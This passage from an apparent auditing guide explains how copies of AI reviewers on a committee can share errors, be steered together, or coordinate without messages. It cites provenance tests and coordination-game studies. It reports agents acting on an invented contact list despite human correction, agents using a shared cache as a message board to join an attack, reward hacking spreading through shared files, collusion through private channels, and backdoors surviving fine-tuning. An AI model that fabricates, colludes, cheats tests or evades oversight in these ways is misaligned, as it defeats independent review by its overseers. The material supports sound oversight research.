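| Shared system prompt | One instruction reaches every agent that receives the prompt | Configuration files and their edit history |
| Shared tool or data source | One false entry misleads every agent that reads it | Tool permissions and request logs |
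| Shared memory | Agents act on a note that one of them left earlier | Storage permissions and the author of each file |
| A person or company able to change any of these | One decision alters several agents | Access rights, contracts and update history |

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The second model can acquire some of the first model's behavior even though it starts from different weights, so an auditor who compares only weights files would miss the connection.

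Most of these checks depend on good records. Reid and colleagues recommend a persistent identity for every instance, not just every model, and a named owner for each. If a log records only that "model A" read a file, the auditor can't tell which of the four copies read it. An account shared by several agents causes the same problem.

Shared memory is easy to overlook because it can connect agents with no common lineage. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Agents that came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed, and the four spent four days searching for it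 although humans repeatedly told them there was no list. The belief began with a message, but agents could then pick it up from the file alone. A table that covered only weights and developers would not have grouped these agents.

### Shared errors and shared steering

Some common causes make agents err together, and others let someone steer them together. An auditor can separate the two by asking whether anyone could change the agents' votes today by altering the cause. Nobody can alter the data that went into a finished model, so overlapping training data leads only to shared errors. A person with access to several agents' settings can steer them, but the agents' mistakes may be unrelated until that person does so.

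Shared weights, prompts, data sources and memory can lead several agents to make the same mistake by accident, or let someone control them deliberately. Suppose the prompt that the four copies of A receive contains nothing about software licences. All four may then approve a change that breaks a licence, though nobody intended it. If someone adds a line telling them to approve everything from a certain contributor, that person is using the same prompt to control them.

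An auditor who measured only shared errors would miss much of what can steer several agents at once. A company that hosts two unrelated models can replace both on the same day, even if they rarely make the same mistake. Outsiders can also exploit shared errors, since someone who knows what lineage A tends to overlook can write a change that takes advantage of it. Neither case requires copies to coordinate on purpose. Whether they do is a separate question for experiments.

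An auditor can check whether someone has changed a shared model by comparing its current outputs with earlier ones. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a statistical test for this. The researchers checked the test for false alarms by comparing each of ten versions of Llama 3 with itself. After 4,000 samples, nine versions produced no false alarms, and the tenth produced them in 8 percent of runs. A positive result shows that behaviour has shifted, but the auditor still needs the update history to find out who shifted it.

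### How far relatedness predicts shared errors

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well the résumé fitted the job description in 1,800 pairs, and compared the ratings with human ones.

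On Hugging Face, the average pair of models agreed on 42 percent of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 13 percent expected from random guessing. On Helm, the figures were 60 percent and 33 percent. A regression over all pairs estimated how much each shared feature adds to agreement. The last row below combines three of its coefficients for two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

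| | Hugging Face | Helm | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline for an average pair | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
| Same developer | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 (not significant) |
| Same base architecture | +0.076 | no data | no data |
| Both models more accurate | +0.050 | +0.136 | +0.086 |

The figures in the résumé column are correlations between the models' departures from the human ratings, not percentages of agreement. On Hugging Face, an average pair of models with the same developer and architecture would agree on about 54 percent of shared errors, compared with 40 percent for a pair that shares neither. On Helm, high accuracy in both models adds about six times as much to agreement as a shared developer does. An auditor therefore can't treat two models as independent just because different companies made them, especially if both are strong.

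Agreement between closely related models can be far above these averages. Two related Llama models, one of which also processes images, agreed on 97 percent of the Helm questions that both got wrong. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 agreed on 99.87 percent, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. The auditor might not have marked that pair in the table using documentation alone.

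These rates don't carry over directly to a committee that votes yes or no. Two reviewers who both wrongly approve a change have made the same mistake, so any pair would agree on 100 percent of shared errors. The auditor needs to know how often both reviewers are wrong at the same time. Kim and colleagues also report a closer measure, agreement on questions where at least one model was wrong. On Hugging Face, the baseline for this measure was 24 percent, and a shared developer and a shared architecture each added about 8 points.

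Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split the chance of a joint mistake into two parts. Take only the changes that the committee ought to reject. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that each of two reviewers wrongly approves such a change, and ρ the correlation between their errors. Then:

chance that both wrongly approve = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

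The first term is the overlap that independent reviewers would have, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If two reviewers each approve 10 percent of bad changes, both approve 1 percent of them when their errors are independent, 3.3 percent when the correlation is 0.26, and 4.2 percent when it is 0.36.

Those two correlations are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues found within and across model families. They tested 15 openly available models from five families on five sets of true and false claims, using probes. These are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether it treats a claim as true. When models were paired across families instead of within them, the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only slightly, from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With a second type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but joint mistakes rose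 from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Under the formula, higher individual error rates can offset a lower correlation. If both reviewers in the less correlated pair wrongly approved 12 percent of bad changes instead of 10, their joint mistakes would return to 4.2 percent.

Replacing a copy of A with an unrelated model may therefore do little for accuracy. It can still help protect against steering, because it takes a vote away from whoever controls A's weights. Gorbett and colleagues studied mistakes made without steering, so their results aren't evidence against using different models for this protection.

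Measuring joint mistakes usually requires knowing the right answers, but Gorbett and colleagues also offer a check that doesn't. An auditor could ask two reviewers separately whether a change is safe to merge, and then whether it is unsafe. If both reviewers say yes to both questions, they share at least one error, whatever the truth about the change. The rate at which this happens is a lower limit on the rate of joint mistakes. The true rate may be much higher, since the check misses cases where both reviewers consistently call an unsafe change safe.

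Another method measures similarity in how models write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected the responses of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. For each pair of models, they compressed responses to the same prompt separately and then together. Two responses that share a lot of structure compress into a smaller combined file than their separate sizes would suggest. They repeated this with the characters in each response shuffled, removed the part of the result that length and character frequencies could explain, and used the remainder as their measure of diversity.

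The measure predicted which pairs of models would choose the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. With accuracy and similarity of meaning held fixed, the correlation between diversity and shared wrong answers was negative on all ten benchmarks and averaged −0.216. It shrank to −0.128 and −0.106 with stronger methods of comparing meaning, so the link is modest. In committees of five models that decided by majority vote, the most diverse committees gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for committees of equally accurate models.

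This helps an auditor who can see only what the agents write. But a similar score may come from prompts or settings as well as weights, so it doesn't identify a common parent. Tieman and Markou used questions with definite answers, and left agents that use tools and exchange messages to future work. The score is better for choosing which pairs to examine than for filling in the row for shared weights.

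### Tests for an undisclosed base model

Vendors don't always name the model they started from. In March 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer found the model's identifier within hours by intercepting the tool's network traffic. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the further training it gave Kimi K2.5. Sometimes even the developer is unknown. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026) reports that Z.AI let people use Ox Alpha before revealing in August that it had made the model.

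If the vendor won't answer and there is no evidence in the traffic, an auditor can test the model's behaviour. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, sent random prompts to a suspect model, a candidate parent and several unrelated control models. They counted how often each of the other models began its response with the same word, or part of a word, as the suspect. If the candidate matched the suspect significantly more often than any control did, they concluded that the suspect descended from the candidate. In tests on more than 600 fairly small models, 90 to 95 percent of the relationships they reported were real, and they found 80 to 90 percent of those that existed.

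The choice of controls affects both false positives and false negatives. Suppose the auditor compares two code-reviewing models and uses general chat models as controls. The reviewers may match each other more often because both specialise in code, and the test would wrongly report a relationship. If one of the controls is a descendant of the candidate, it raises the baseline match rate and can hide a real relationship.

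Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, use multiple-choice questions instead. They look for questions where the candidate parent gives a confident wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely gives, and keep the best 40. They then ask the suspect model these questions, with the options in different orders, and count how many of the parent's wrong answers it repeats. In one example, the parent was Qwen-2.5-7B. Its instruction-tuned version repeated 39 of the 40 answers, while a separately trained Qwen model repeated 10. With randomly chosen questions, the figures were 32 and 21.

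Across 770 pairs of models, the test detected 87.8 percent of related pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of unrelated pairs. Four older tests, including the one from Nikolić and colleagues, detected 7 to 19 percent under the same conditions. Much of that gap came from differences in prompt format. When Zhang and colleagues used plain prompts throughout, their test detected 90 percent and the best older one 82 percent. Their test also detected 93.5 percent of related pairs when the models ran with different prompts, settings and retrieved documents.

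A test with a 1 percent false positive rate can still mislead an auditor who tries many candidates. If the auditor compares a reviewer with 50 possible parents, one of them real, the test has about a 0.88 chance of flagging the real parent and will produce an average of 0.49 false matches among the other 49. More than a third of all matches would then be false. Zhang and colleagues advise against using their scores as the sole basis for attribution, and their results assume that the vendor isn't trying to evade the test. The test also requires the candidate parent's scores for its possible next words, so the parent's weights must be public or its developer must help.

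Other tests require more access. Developers usually train a model on examples in random order, and later examples leave stronger traces than earlier ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses this to check whether a suspect model's behaviour reflects the order of a particular developer's training examples. An unrelated model would match that order only by chance, so the false positive rate has a provable limit, but the test needs the developer's training records. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) traces lineage from the weights, for auditors who can obtain them.

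Heavy retraining weakens the behavioural evidence, so Nikolić and colleagues expect their test to miss some descendants. The method in *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) has a similar limit with image generators. It usually matched lightly modified models to their base, but rarely matched those heavily fine-tuned for style. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that two models are unrelated, though it may be some evidence that they no longer make the same mistakes.

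### The committee's table

To fill in the table for the seven-reviewer committee, the auditor needs to know how the company runs it. Suppose the four copies of A (A1 to A4) share a system prompt, while the fine-tuned version F and model B each have their own. A1, A2, F and B look up known security flaws in the same database. No reviewers share memory. A's developer hosts the four copies and can replace their weights, while F runs from a separate file. One administrator at the company can edit the prompts of all six AI reviewers. The human reviewer reads only the code. In the table, E means that a cause could make reviewers err together, and S means that someone could use it to steer them together.

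| Cause | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | F | B | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of A | E, S | E, S | E, S | E, S | ? | – | – |
| Overlapping training data | E | E | E | E | E | E | – |
| System prompt of A1 to A4 | E, S | E, S | E, S | E, S | – | – | – |
| Security database | E, S | E, S | – | – | E, S | E, S | – |
| Shared memory | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Developer of A | S | S | S | S | ? | – | – |
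| Prompt administrator | S | S | S | S | S | S | – |

The administrator can reach six reviewers, one more than it takes to pass a change. The database reaches four, including model B, so a false entry could block a change but not pass one. The letters don't show how strong a link is. Training data probably connects B with A much more weakly than the shared weights connect A1 with A2. Where a measured rate of joint mistakes is available, the auditor can replace an E with it. The auditor can also use the rows to work out the minimum number of causes behind a decision.

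Both question marks concern the fine-tuned version, F, and they matter because a change needs five votes to pass. If F belongs with A, one weights file influences five reviewers, enough to pass a change over the objections of B and the human. If it doesn't, the file influences four, enough to block a change but not to pass one.

Knowing that F descends from A doesn't settle the matter, because a descendant can move far from its parent. Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi, but eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports a Cursor vice president as saying that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. That share measures effort, not how many of Kimi's mistakes Composer 2 kept.

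For shared errors, the auditor can measure the overlap directly. The company could give A, F and B a set of old changes whose flaws are now known, and count how often each pair wrongly approves the same change. If F and A share many more wrong approvals than B and A, and F's own error rate doesn't explain the difference, F gets an E. Judging by the two Llama models, this is the more likely result after light fine-tuning.

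Whether steering A also affects F depends on when someone changes A's weights and how the company stores F. F has its own file, so changing A today won't affect it unless the company later fine-tunes a new version from the altered model. A change made before the fine-tuning may remain in F. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) found that a hidden trigger in a base model could still work after other developers had fine-tuned it. If F were instead a small set of extra weights that the operator loads on top of A, as some fine-tuned versions are, replacing A would also change F.

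With separate files, an attacker who gains control of A's weights today gets four votes. A developer who hid a trigger in A before the fine-tuning might get five, enough to pass a change without B or the human.

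## Test whether copies coordinate without exchanging messages

The table of common causes shows an auditor which reviewers a single cause could influence. To test whether copies of A would also coordinate by themselves, the auditor can give them a task that they can only complete together, close every communication channel between them, and count how often they succeed. No published standard describes such a test for audits, so this design borrows from research in which language models play coordination games.

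The task needs at least two equally good solutions, because if one is clearly best, unrelated agents will find it as easily as copies will. The earlier example, in which each reviewer can approve only one of two rival changes, suits the seven-reviewer committee.

### Self-play, cross-play and the wording of the prompt

In self-play, the auditor pairs two copies of model A. In cross-play, the auditor pairs a copy of A with an instance of a different model, B, and keeps everything else about the task the same. If A does as well with B as with another copy of A, the ability to coordinate isn't special to copies, and the auditor has to consider a larger group.

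A prompt that calls the partner a copy can also change how a model acts, whether or not the statement is true. The auditor can separate this effect from the effect of shared weights by running four conditions:

| | Prompt doesn't identify the partner | Prompt calls the partner a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Partner is a copy | Effect of shared weights | Shared weights and the statement together |
| Partner is a different model | Baseline | Effect of the statement alone |

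Each condition needs several wordings, and the options need to appear in different orders. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), pairs of different models played a game in which two players want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other football. Eleven of the twelve pairings coordinated mostly or entirely on the opera. The opera was both the first player's favourite and the first option listed, so this game alone can't show which of the two led the models to choose it.

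If all four copies of A receive the rival changes in the same order, a habit of picking the first one is enough to give that change four approvals. The auditor should therefore shuffle the options separately for each copy when testing why the copies agree, but keep the order the reviewers would actually see when testing whether they would agree in the real committee.

### The coordination index

Suppose that n instances each choose one option, and that mⱼ of them choose option j. The coordination index is the probability that two different instances, picked at random, chose the same option:

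CI = Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

The first instance picked chose option j with probability mⱼ/n. If it did, mⱼ − 1 of the remaining n − 1 instances also chose j, so the second instance picked matches it with probability (mⱼ − 1)/(n − 1). Multiplying these two probabilities and summing over all options gives the formula. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) takes the index from earlier experiments on people.

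If seven of ten instances of A choose one rival change and three choose the other, the index is (7 × 6 + 3 × 2) / (10 × 9) = 48/90, or about 0.53. That is hardly better than chance, because instances choosing at random between two options would match half the time. With five options, they would match only a fifth of the time, so the same index would be evidence of strong agreement. Aharon and colleagues therefore also multiply the index by the number of options, so that random choice always scores about 1. The ten instances score 1.07 with two options and would score 2.67 with five.

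Ten instances are also too few, because ten tosses of a fair coin split seven to three or more unevenly about a third of the time.

The index measures agreement between pairs, but a vote may need a larger group. If four of the ten instances are picked at random, the probability that all four chose the same change is only 0.17 (35 of 210 combinations). A lineage whose members match in more than half of all pairs may therefore rarely vote as a block of four.

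The natural counterpart for cross-play is the chance that one instance of A and one of B make the same choice. If seven in ten instances of A choose the first change but only three in ten instances of B do, this chance is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, lower than A's score of 0.53 with itself.

### Agreement that nobody asked for

People often solve such problems by choosing the option that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Two strangers trying to name the same number between 1 and 100 often choose 1, 50 or 100. Aharon and colleagues tested whether more than 20 language models do something similar. They used 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had asked around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They asked each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders.

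The questions came with different instructions. Under "pick", the model chose an option. Under "coordinate", it earned points only if another language model chose the same one. The table gives the normalised index, averaged over the questions, for people and for two families of models.

| | Amsterdam, pick | Amsterdam, coordinate | Nottingham, pick | Nottingham, coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
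| People | 1.12 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| Llama models | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 2.14 |

The instruction to coordinate raised the human scores by 0.73 and 0.98, but the models' scores by only 0.15 to 0.29. Most of the models' agreement was already there when they had no reason to agree. An auditor who ran only the "coordinate" version would mistake this similarity for coordination. On one question, which offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing, the models scored 2.8 when they simply picked and 2.71 when they tried to match.

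Models coordinated substantially better when the group was restricted to one family, which Aharon and colleagues attribute to less varied output. Each family in the table combines different versions of a model, such as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, so this is evidence about related versions more than about identical copies. The prompt also described the partner only as "another LLM".

More reasoning did not clearly improve coordination. Aharon and colleagues ran OpenAI's open models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and higher effort sometimes made coordination worse. The larger model often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option on the list, which does not help when its partner sees the options in a different order.

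The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect. One question asked the models to pick one of five times of the week. When the prompt told them to choose as a person from Nottingham would, nearly all of them chose Saturday night, and the score rose to 4.74 out of 5. Two randomly chosen answers then matched about 95 percent of the time. A sentence in a shared prompt can therefore produce nearly complete agreement, even among different models and even if none of them can predict a partner's choice. The auditor should run the test with the committee's real prompts as well as neutral ones.

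### Shared conventions that only some models have

The questions in Amsterdam and Nottingham offered options that might stand out. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) instead tested models on a game in which the best outcome depends on an arbitrary code. Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob tries to guess which it is. Alice can turn on a light that Bob sees, or leave it off, without losing points. She can also remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal, which loses 5 points, or end the game, which earns 1 point. The pair earns 10 points if Bob guesses correctly and loses 10 if he guesses wrong. Bob can also decline to guess, which earns half a point.

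The light could mean "cat" or "dog", and either code earns the full 10 points if both players use it. Removing the wall always earns 5. If Bob reads the light correctly with probability p, signalling earns 20p − 10 on average, so it beats removing the wall only when p is above 0.75. Unlike strangers, copies that shared a code could easily meet this condition.

Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean "cat", so it coordinated well with itself. In one game with GPT-5.2, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, then chose its usual one. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, read the light as "dog", and the pair lost.

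Hayler and colleagues then told the models that the other player was an identical instance. GPT-5.2, playing Alice, had removed the wall in about 75 percent of cases. Now it did so in about 5 percent, and otherwise turned on the light whichever animal it saw. A light that is always on gives Bob no information, so his guess would be right half the time and earn nothing on average, compared with 5 points for the safe option. When two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, saw a dog, they removed the wall around 50 percent of the time, down from over 95 percent. The models acted as if they shared a code with their copies when they did not, and coordination got worse.

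The researchers also had models write a program for both roles instead of playing move by move. The relevant test pairs Alice from one program with Bob from another that the same model wrote in a separate run. A single program that plays both roles will agree with itself, so its score is no evidence about whether copies coordinate. The table gives the average points.

| Model | One program in both roles | Separate programs, same model | Programs by different models |
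|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |

Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, summarise Hayler's work as showing that frontier agents coordinate well with copies of their own model. In this game, that is true of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 when they write programs, but Claude Opus 4.5 did worse with itself than with other models because its separate runs usually chose opposite codes. Each figure in the middle column comes from only three pairs of programs, so the exact values are uncertain, but the contrast between 10 and −7.5 is too large to ignore. GPT-5.2 also shared a code with its copies in one format but not in another. An auditor therefore can't assume that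 a result for one model or type of task holds for another.

Small changes in wording affected the game too. When the researchers replaced "on" and "off" with a red and a blue light, the GPT models removed the wall more often. Some programs matched the animals to the signals in alphabetical order, which translation can reverse, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German. Copies instructed in different languages might therefore lose a code that they share in English.

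Newer models show no steady trend in how often they remove the wall. The table gives the share of cases in which each one, playing Alice, did so without being told that Bob was a copy.

| Model | Low reasoning effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

GPT-5.6 Sol took the safe option far less often than the older GPT-5.2. In a separate comparison of four models, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned exactly the safe score of 5 points with itself, whereas Gemini 3 Pro had relied on its code. The four models averaged 4.5 points with copies of themselves and 2.9 with each other. Each pairing played five games, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

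The problem went away when every prompt included a general rule to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. All 16 combinations of the four models then scored exactly 5. The models coordinated through the shared prompt, and unrelated models did so just as well as copies did.

### Coordination between unrelated models

Within weeks, *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping group of researchers, reported much better results. The study used GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model was asked to write a program for a cooperative game that would work with independently written partners. The model ran its program with itself and revised it. Each run started in a new session without access to the others.

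One of the games was Overcooked V2, in which two players share a kitchen. In one kitchen, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 198 on average in self-play and 191 when programs from separate runs played together. A standard training method based on self-play scored 172 in self-play and 36 with independent partners in the same kitchen. The coding agents had the best scores with independent partners in all six kitchens, but in the hardest case, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 209 in self-play to 120 with independent partners.

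The programs also worked well with those of other model families. If A coordinates as well with B as with itself, all six AI reviewers on the committee would be a candidate group, which a list based only on lineage would leave out.

Unlike the reviewers, these programs could be tested and revised. They could also watch each other and adapt, because a kitchen game lasts for many moves, while a reviewer casts a single vote without seeing what anyone else does. The results are evidence that the newest models can prepare for an unknown partner, but the rival-changes task is still needed to test whether they can match a single choice.

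### Games in which the prompt calls the partner a copy

Copies may also face a conflict between their own gain and the group's. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) used a 20-round public goods game. In each round, a player receives 10 points and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally among the players.

In the first two studies, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. Each model was told either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing itself. These games measure how a model responds to the false statement and give no evidence about how real copies play. The table shows how much the false statement changed the average contribution when both players had the same goal.

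| Goal in both prompts | GPT-4o | Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective welfare, first study | −2.25 | −0.44 | −1.10 | −2.83 |
| Collective welfare, second study | −0.47 | −0.26 | +0.35 | −0.08 |
| Own payoff, first study | +2.98 | +3.25 | +1.96 | +2.64 |
| Own payoff, second study | +0.15 | +0.53 | −0.47 | −0.63 |

In the first study, the statement made models with a collective goal give less and models with a selfish goal give more. In the second, the researchers reworded the prompts, stopped asking for reasons, and no longer repeated the partner's name each round. Most of the effect disappeared, and in some cases it reversed. An auditor who tested a single wording could have concluded either that models favour their copies or that they distrust them.

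In the third study, four real copies of one model played each game. When the prompt correctly identified the other players and set a collective goal, Sonnet 4 gave up to about 2.5 points more per round, and Llama 4 gave up to 1.5 more. With a selfish goal, Qwen3 gave up to 2.5 points more, Llama 4 gave less, and Sonnet 4's giving did not change significantly. GPT-4o's giving did not change significantly under any goal. Seven of the twelve comparisons were statistically significant.

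The payoffs connect this game to the twin prisoner's dilemma. With four players, a player who contributes a point gets back 0.4, a loss of 0.6 if the others' choices stay fixed. If all four copies contribute a point, each gets back 1.6, a gain of 0.6. A model that treats its copies' choices as tied to its own therefore has a reason to give more. But in the first study, where the models did explain their choices, they seldom mentioned that they were playing themselves. Long and Teplica remain uncertain why contributions changed.

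The players also learned the total contribution after every round, so they could respond to each other from the second round onwards, and only the first round tests coordination without any exchange of information. In the first study, most of the models already differed by 2 to 3 points in that round. For the committee, the auditor should likewise treat only votes cast before any result is visible as made without exchanging information.

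### Shared files and private channels

Agents can exchange information without a messaging tool. Abrahamsson and colleagues gave each of four agents a short arithmetic task and a place to store notes. Two of the tasks were halves of one calculation, and neither agent could finish without the other's result. The prompts described this storage as a convenience for each agent's own work and didn't mention that other agents existed or could see it.

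With the shared store, both agents gave the correct joint answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment independently. When each agent had a private store with the same commands, they succeeded in none of the 50 runs in either version. The agents therefore communicated through the shared store. One wrote a number and the other read it and gave an answer that depended on it, though neither had to intend to communicate.

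The prompt included an ordinary instruction to check the workspace again before submitting. With this instruction, GPT-6 Astra's agents read each other's entries in all 50 runs. Without it, they did so in 1 of 50, because they checked the workspace only at the start, when it was empty.

Such channels also exist outside experiments. Abrahamsson and colleagues report that in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's evaluation environments turned a shared cache for software packages into a message board. The evaluation organisation METR counted about 1,200 agents on it, roughly 700 of which took part in an attack on Hugging Face's systems. An auditor testing for coordination without messages must therefore give every instance its own storage and cache, and check that none can see another's files.

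Vaid studied how cheating spreads through a similar channel in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026). Agents received programming problems with one faulty test. The rules forbade writing code just to pass that test, but 7 percent of agents working alone did so. In teams, the channel was a shared file listing the code each member had submitted in the previous round and whether it had been accepted. An agent could see that a teammate's cheat had worked and copy it.

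But cheating had already risen to 33 percent in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to one line in the teams' prompt, which told agents that their code would count as accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When single agents received the same line, 30 of 68 cheated. The first rise therefore came from the shared prompt, but someone who only compared teams with single agents might have attributed it to agents influencing each other.

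Researchers can also open a channel on purpose. In Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues' *COLOSSEUM* (2026), agents share out tasks such as software tickets or hospital patients, and two of them get a private channel. The researchers measure whether those two benefit at the others' expense. An agent's regret is the extra reward it could have earned by changing only its own action. The coalition advantage compares the average regret in the two groups:

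coalition advantage = mean regret outside the coalition − mean regret inside it

If the two agents with the channel have an average regret of 0.1 and the rest have 0.4, the coalition advantage is 0.3. A group can also have an advantage because its members have easier tasks, so Nakamura and colleagues compare each result with a run that has no private channel.

With no instruction to collude, the advantage increased for 11 of the 19 models tested. This is weak evidence, because any increase counted. If the channel had no effect, about half the models would still show some increase, and 11 or more would do so about 32 percent of the time. When the prompt told the pair to maximise their joint reward, the advantage increased for 15 models. Nakamura and colleagues note that they knew in advance which agents formed the coalition, and that they can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect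 of having more room to communicate.

An auditor could use the measure to test for silent coordination, which the experiment doesn't do. The auditor would close the channel, compute the advantage of a group of copies, and repeat the run with unrelated models in the same seats. The test works only for tasks that reward agents individually, so it doesn't suit a simple vote on one change.

### Separating similarity from coupling

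Two agents are similar if they respond to the same input in the same way. They are coupled if something that happens to one changes what the other does. Similar agents agree, but many coupled agents do too, so the auditor has to interfere with one agent to tell the difference. For example, the auditor could add a comment favouring the second rival change to A1's material and leave A2's material alone. If A2's choices shift as well, information has passed between them. If they don't, the agreement must have another source, such as the weights or the prompt.

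Reading another agent's work isn't enough to show coupling. In one of Abrahamsson's runs, two agents working on unrelated problems both stored their results under the name "eighth_term". One later read the other's number, noted that it was wrong, and submitted its own answer. The logs would show an exchange of information, even though the exchange had no effect on the answer.

An auditor who can't interfere with the committee can use past votes if the company has run it more than once on the same changes. If the copies agree only because they are similar, they should agree as often across runs as within one. Suppose A1 and A2 agree in 90 percent of cases within a run, and A1's vote from one run agrees with A2's vote from another in 88 percent. Similarity then accounts for almost all of the agreement. A larger gap would point to a channel, or to something else the copies share within a run,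 such as a random seed. This comparison applies a standard statistical idea to copies, and nobody has validated it for audits.

Coordination through expectations is harder to isolate because it needs no channel, and interfering with one copy doesn't change the other. The auditor can compare how often copies agree when each is simply asked to choose with how often they agree when they succeed only by matching. More agreement in the second case is evidence that they take their partner into account. If the increase is larger in self-play than in cross-play, or appears only when the prompt calls the partner a copy, that is evidence that they rely on having the same weights.

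An auditor who can see inside the models can also use a 2026 method that compares the agents' hidden states, which are the numbers a neural network computes while it processes its input. For each pair of agents, the method estimates the mutual information between their hidden states, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. These estimates set the strength of the links in a network of agents, which an algorithm divides where the links are weakest. In simulations, the method found the coalitions that the researchers had programmed, and correctly found none among agents that behaved alike without exchanging information.

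This method is harder to apply to copies because, if A1 and A2 read the same change, their hidden states will vary together from one change to the next even if the two are isolated. The auditor would have to hold the input fixed or compare the result with copies from separate runs. In the tests on a language model, team labels in the prompt outweighed conflicting patterns of interaction, so a prompt that merely calls the reviewers a team could make them look like a coalition. The method also needs access to hidden states, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually don't have.

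### What a negative result shows

If copies of A fail the rival-changes task, the auditor has evidence that this version of A, with these prompts and settings, rarely settles on a common choice in this task. More trials let the auditor rule out lower rates of success. With no successes in 50 independent trials, the true success rate could be as high as 5.8 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. That rate might be acceptable for a committee that votes once a month but not for one that votes hundreds of times a day.

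A negative result is weak evidence about other prompts, since one sentence about checking the workspace determined whether GPT-6 Astra's agents read each other's entries. The auditor should therefore repeat the test after any change to the model, the prompts or the tools. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Nakamura and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by using realistic tasks, but they didn't measure it.

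Failing to coordinate also doesn't show that copies are independent. GPT-5.2's instances acted alike when they kept turning on the light, and they failed because the game required them to distinguish two cases. In an ordinary vote on one change, copies only need to act alike to vote as a bloc. Copies of A that can't settle on one of two rival changes may still all approve the same faulty change, and those four votes would need only one more approval to pass it.

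## Work out which joint actions copies can carry out

Because copies come from the same model, some joint actions are easier for them and others are impossible. An auditor therefore has to work out, for each dangerous outcome, what the copies would have to do together to produce it.

### Several ways to win and no way to choose one

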